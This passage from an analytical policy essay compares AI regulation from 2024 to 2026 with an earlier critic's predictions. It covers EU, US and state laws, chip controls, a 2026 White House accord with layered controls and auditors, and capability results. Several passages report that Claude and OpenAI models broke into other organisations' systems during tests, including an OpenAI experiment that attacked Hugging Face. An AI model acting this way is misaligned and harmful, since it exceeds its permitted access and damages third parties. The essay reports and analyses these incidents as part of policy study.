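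### Three laws in 2024

The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI. After ChatGPT came out, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. They also kept the older parts of the bill, which is evidence against the idea that worry about powerful models pushes out concern for present harms. The Act bans some practices, such as using only a person's personality or profile to predict that they will commit a crime, and it regulates "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, credit and education.

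The added rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold, and it lets the European Commission designate others. The Commission has estimated that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies make them, so the strictest rules do not apply to most small developers.

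Recital 110 of the Act describes systemic risk very broadly, though it creates no duties of its own. It starts with major accidents and disruption to critical sectors, then goes on to models that replicate themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The drafters evidently saw no need to choose between the problems that concerned O'Shaughnessy and those that concerned OpenAI.

The timetable supports that reading a little less well. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 February 2025 as the date the bans took effect and 2 August 2025 as the date for the rules on general-purpose models. Most of the remaining provisions, including the rules on high-risk uses, were originally due a year later. These rules reach far more companies and depend on technical standards that did not yet exist, which seems a likelier reason for the wait than a preoccupation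 with superintelligence.

Colorado's governor signed a law on 17 May 2024 that fits O'Shaughnessy's priorities almost exactly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required both the developers and the users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also gave people facing an important decision the right to be told that AI was involved, to correct wrong data about themselves and to appeal, to a human where feasible. The duties were to begin on 1 February 2026, but a second law postponed them to 30 June, as Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records. Lawmakers wanted more time to consider revisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025). Employers and AI companies had objected to the cost, and superintelligence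 played no part in the delay.

California's legislature went furthest towards the kind of rule he had warned about. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of which is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

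The bill did not require developers to get a licence before training a model. Its $100 million threshold partly met O'Shaughnessy's concern for smaller competitors, and so did applying the shutdown duty only to copies the developer still controlled. A company that published its model openly would not have had to recall copies on other people's computers. It would still have had to take reasonable care against what those people might do with them, a duty that open-source developers strongly disliked.

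California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and ignored whether anyone was using them for sensitive decisions. He warned that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. His objection is close to O'Shaughnessy's preference for rules about uses, but Newsom did not dismiss the danger and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

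In the same message, Newsom said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. JURIST counted three on election content, and GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* mentions two that protect performers from AI copies of their likenesses, a concern O'Shaughnessy had also cited. Legislators spent months debating catastrophic risks and still passed bills on both catastrophic and known risks, so their choices are better evidence against distraction than Newsom's, which Swoboda and colleagues cited.

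By the end of 2025, neither Congress nor any state had enacted a law requiring a licence to train an AI model. Altman's licensing proposal of May 2023, the one that had most worried O'Shaughnessy, never became law.

### Chips

The Biden administration did become more extreme on the other costly measure O'Shaughnessy discussed, restricting chip exports. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to nearly the whole world. Eighteen close allies and partners were exempt from most of the limits, while most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

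The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. None of these reasons depends on superintelligence, and the first broad chip controls on China date from October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Still, officials in the Biden White House expected AI to advance very fast. Ben Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, said in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that systems close to what people call AGI would probably arrive during Trump's second term. A government that expects this has more reason to ration chips to countries like Switzerland and India. This expectation probably made the rule broader, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

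In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Biden administration's rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and agreed to allow them in July. In December, Trump said he would let China buy the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. O'Shaughnessy had feared that controls would keep getting harsher, but by the end of 2025 the government was loosening them.

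### When safety lost favour

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* notes. This ended the reporting rule for large models, but also the order's instructions on tenant screening, hiring and predictive policing. If attention to catastrophic risk had been holding back work on present harms, that work should have gained in 2025, when the US government lost interest in AI safety.

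In February 2025, France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit in Paris and gave much more room to jobs, inclusion and the environment. This is the best evidence for a trade-off, because the safety theme shrank as the agenda broadened. But the summit produced a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which neither the United States nor Britain signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he warned against excessive regulation of any kind.

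Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At Bletchley, the UK government had said that the institute would explore everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. Now it said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among its priorities. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names but kept working on dangerous capabilities, which proved harder to abandon than work on bias. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's main guidance on AI risk.

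Congress did pass one important protection, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators introduced the bill in 2024, when policymakers still emphasized AI safety, and it passed almost unanimously, so the later shift away from safety had little to do with its success.

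Both kinds of protection probably depend on a government's willingness to regulate AI companies at all, and they fell together when that willingness disappeared. A simple trade-off between them doesn't fit these events, though some staff or money could still have been diverted under Biden. The change of president altered too much at once to isolate a smaller effect like that.

The voluntary 2023 commitments were a weak fallback. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each pledge. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. That pledge was among those most closely tied to dangerous future models, so the scores give little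 sign that companies were neglecting bias to prepare for superintelligence. The scores understate work that companies keep secret, which is a particular problem for security.

### The states return to frontier models

Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. An analysis of SB 53 by the California State Assembly, written before it became law, described it as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not prescribe a particular safety standard.

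| Measure | Models or developers covered | Government permission to train? | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ operations | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed over 10²⁵ operations | No | In effect since August 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
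| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | No | Signed, to take effect in January 2026 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These laws are much less burdensome than the licensing O'Shaughnessy had in mind, but they also do much less to stop a developer from building something dangerous.

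SB 53 and RAISE were unusual among state AI laws. By the summer of 2025, 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks both bills and resolutions, but no state had yet enacted a law like these two. California also kept legislating on present harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children and people at risk of suicide.

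On 11 December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Carnegie's own later work

By then, Carnegie was helping to shape frontier policy. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, together with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 was meant to implement the recommendations in the group's final report of June 2025. The group wanted policy based on evidence, but it did not limit evidence to harms that had already happened. In its draft report, it wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon go off to predict that it would cause enormous damage. The group therefore set a lower threshold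 for acting than O'Shaughnessy had, at least for undemanding measures such as making companies disclose what they know.

In September 2024, Carnegie also published a paper on "if-then commitments" by Holden Karnofsky, a visiting scholar there and a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker whose influence worried Loi and colleagues. Under such a commitment, a developer promises in advance that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, work will continue only once specific protections are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep that ability out of reach of the public and thieves, and delay release until it could do so.

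This partly answers O'Shaughnessy's objection to costly policy, because developers take the expensive steps only after tests detect the ability. The approach works only if the tests detect the ability in time and someone holds the developer to its promise. Karnofsky acknowledged that the science of such tests was young. A few months later he joined Anthropic, one of the companies making these promises.

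## AI capability and superintelligence policy in 2026

### The four doubts, three years on

Scaling did not falter as O'Shaughnessy suspected it might. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In November 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index doesn't show why models improved, but since late 2024 companies have also trained them to reason at length before answering, so O'Shaughnessy may have been partly right that progress would need new methods as well as scaling.

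The money hasn't run out either. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Investors are still keen. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, so O'Shaughnessy could still be right that companies can't keep this up.

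O'Shaughnessy's doubt about reliability has held up best. OpenAI reported in November that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, had completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Agents that fail this often are not reliable, let alone provably reliable. Still, he expected gradual improvement, and the success rate doubled in seven months.

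Driving, O'Shaughnessy's main counterexample to the claim that AI is becoming general, is much weaker evidence now than it was in 2023. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. But the computer scientist Cal Newport notes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that self-driving systems have very little to do with large language models. Waymo's success shows that heavy investment in driving eventually worked, not that any single system is becoming good at everything. O'Shaughnessy's harder examples, emotional intelligence and leadership, are difficult to measure.

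### Who makes the discoveries?

A result from October 2026 is a good test of O'Shaughnessy's claim that scientists deserve the credit for AI's discoveries because they framed the problems. The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis that the number of steps needed must grow exponentially: for some fixed number *c* above zero, no algorithm could solve every case in 2^(*cn*) steps.

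Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis. The notation means the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so on large enough problems the algorithm runs faster than 2^(*cn*) for any positive constant *c*. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

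People had posed the problem decades earlier, and people also built and trained the model. O'Shaughnessy credited scientists with the ideas that made problems tractable, which was reasonable for the discoveries of 2023. His claim is wrong about this discovery because, on Anthropic's account, no scientist had to supply that idea.

The result is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which would need much broader abilities. 3-SAT is a precisely stated problem, and a proof about it is either right or wrong. Most of what governments and companies do has no such test. In the same month, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. But the result does undermine O'Shaughnessy's argument that AI only seems autonomous because people overlook the humans behind it. That makes superintelligence more plausible than it was in 2023, though it doesn't show when it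 might arrive.

### The 2026 accord

By mid-2026 the Trump administration had returned to overseeing frontier models, mainly as a security matter. In June Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their newest models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the role of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden sees the framework as a continuation of the 2023 commitments, now focused on cybersecurity and national security.

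Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the accord is about frontier models in general, including those already in use. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for all AI, and he signed an order the same day directing federal agencies to use the term.

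Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
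3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg drafted the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

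The accord set no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to its text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. They would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have one meet by the end of January, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have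 no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has reached a conclusion about its models.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven in July, eight more in September | Six |
| Models covered | Mostly new models that passed a set level of ability | Frontier models in training and in use |
| Main dangers named | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, bias, privacy, deceptive AI-made content | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, models entering systems they shouldn't |
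| Outside checks | External red-teaming | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord fixes one of the faults O'Shaughnessy found in the 2023 commitments, because companies can't avoid its controls by pointing out that a model is already on the market. It makes another fault worse, because none of its four layers covers bias, privacy or jobs, which the 2023 commitments at least touched on. But it is more specific about who inside a company has to check what. If the auditors are competent and the companies give them enough access, it could be more useful than the 2023 commitments, at least against the dangers it covers.

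### Who was at the table

Five days after the lunch, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It closely resembles the security forums that O'Shaughnessy had warned about in his third question. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is building the system companies will use to report breaches and other incidents.

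The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". Work and civil rights are not on that list. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not include discussion of new laws or rules.

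The guest list for the September lunch was narrower still. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained the replies to the invitation and reported them in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*. Apart from Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who hosted, the replies listed ten officials and 19 executives and investors, but nobody from a trade union, a civil rights group, a university or another government. The Biden White House had at least consulted other governments and met labour and civil rights leaders in 2023. Just before the lunch, Trump said that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026).

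In August the largest AI companies agreed to the framework that the June order had called for, but the administration didn't plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful ones. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to one of its own offices.

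However, Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair of the task force, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump also promised that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but this is much less than giving them seats on it.

Fear of superintelligence was probably only part of the cause. The hacking incidents gave the administration a reason unrelated to hypothetical systems to bring in security officials. This White House had also preferred to deal with company executives since long before the incidents, so civil society might well have been missing from a lunch about ordinary AI too. O'Shaughnessy predicted the outcome well, but its causes were more mixed than he described.

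### A ban and a waiting period

Some 2026 proposals would restrict AI far more than the accord would. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the technology. It hasn't become law. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. If the list of precursors is that broad, this is a serious problem. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

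Amodei opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he instead proposed a law for the leading developers. They would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs, and the government could block training it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

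Supporters of such measures point out that models broke into real systems during tests and that AI is doing a growing share of the work of building its successors.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would shape the rules to suit itself. O'Shaughnessy had a similar worry about licensing in 2023, and the plan's closest equivalent to a licence is a government power to block training. The charge fits the plan's compulsory assessments and resident evaluators better than its waiting period. Rich companies can more easily afford the assessments and evaluators, so these requirements could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals unless the law exempted those rivals. The waiting period would burden the leading companies most, and in November those included Anthropic.

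So far the opponents of costly rules have won in Washington. A draft of the June order gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump postponed signing it after industry figures, including Sacks, objected, and that the final version allowed 30 days for the review, which is voluntary.

The drawbacks of the Sanders and Casar bill are as serious as O'Shaughnessy feared. But he expected little benefit because he thought superintelligence was remote. A supporter of Amodei's plan no longer needs to assume that it is near, because outside testing would also help against more immediate dangers, such as a model breaking into a company's computers.

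### Rules on present harms

Rules against discrimination by AI suffered setbacks in 2026. The EU's rules on high-risk uses were due to start in August, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards still weren't ready. The same deal did address one present harm by adding a ban on AI made to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

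Colorado gave up more when, in May 2026, it replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it came into force. The narrower replacement, due to begin in January 2027, drops the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It relies mostly on telling people when a system has helped make an important decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. In August, civil rights advocates warned that new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI at all (Brown, 2026, *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*).

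Protections for children did better, largely because courts and state officials acted without waiting for a new federal AI law. California's companion chatbot law took effect in January. Character.AI, a companion service that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, announced its bankruptcy in October. When it proposed to sell its users' chats, 42 state attorneys general objected. In December, after a buyer had won the auction for its platform, the company said the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.

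Interest in frontier models revived in Washington during 2026 while rules on hiring and credit got weaker, but the timing doesn't fit the trade-off that O'Shaughnessy predicted. The EU deal and Colorado's new law both came before the June order and months before the accord, and the pressure behind them came from businesses that didn't want the cost. Attention to superintelligence is easier to blame for what the accord left out. Six of the most powerful AI companies were willing to sign something, and the White House didn't ask them for anything on discrimination or lost work, though there's no sign that it would have done so otherwise.

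### The evolutionary view in 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest recent version of O'Shaughnessy's view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new ability in a laboratory changes little until people use it, and that adoption is slow where mistakes could do serious harm. They cite a sepsis prediction tool, sold by the medical software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stay slow for high-stakes tasks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes these passages. The group expects AI to transform the world within years.

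The sepsis case is good evidence about hospitals but much weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish training it, without going through a regulator. The break-ins of 2026 also happened during testing, when slow adoption could not yet have protected anyone.

Other critics repeat O'Shaughnessy's political argument. Salvaggio's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He warns that making AGI the goal excludes most of the people it would affect, and points out that labour unions have had little say even though the aim is to transform work. The article, from March 2025, predates most of the results described above, and the researchers might answer differently now. Persuasion's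 *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that apocalyptic stories risk drowning out the sober public debate that AI deserves.

In September 2026, after the hacking incidents, Newport still thought that nobody knew how to build superintelligence. He argues that scaling language models won't be nearly enough and that many key innovations are missing. Companies reply that their models will make those innovations themselves, which Newport dismisses as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He gives little technical argument for dismissing it, and the 3-SAT result a month later made it harder to be sure what models can't invent. But an algorithm for a logic problem isn't a better AI model, so a weaker version of his doubt is still reasonable.

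Newport worries about engineers who believe in superintelligence, whereas O'Shaughnessy worried about officials who do. Newport thinks people who believe they are in a race for humanity's future care less about the damage they do. His example is an experiment that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his view, OpenAI ran reckless tests because it wanted a high score on a hacking benchmark that it saw as a step towards superintelligence, though he concedes that a planned stock market listing may also have played a part. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which gives the charge of negligence some support.

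Newport expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind rather than extinction, and he wants outside intervention because he doubts that the companies will reform themselves. Amodei now also wants outsiders to restrain the leading labs, although he and Newport disagree completely about whether superintelligence is coming.
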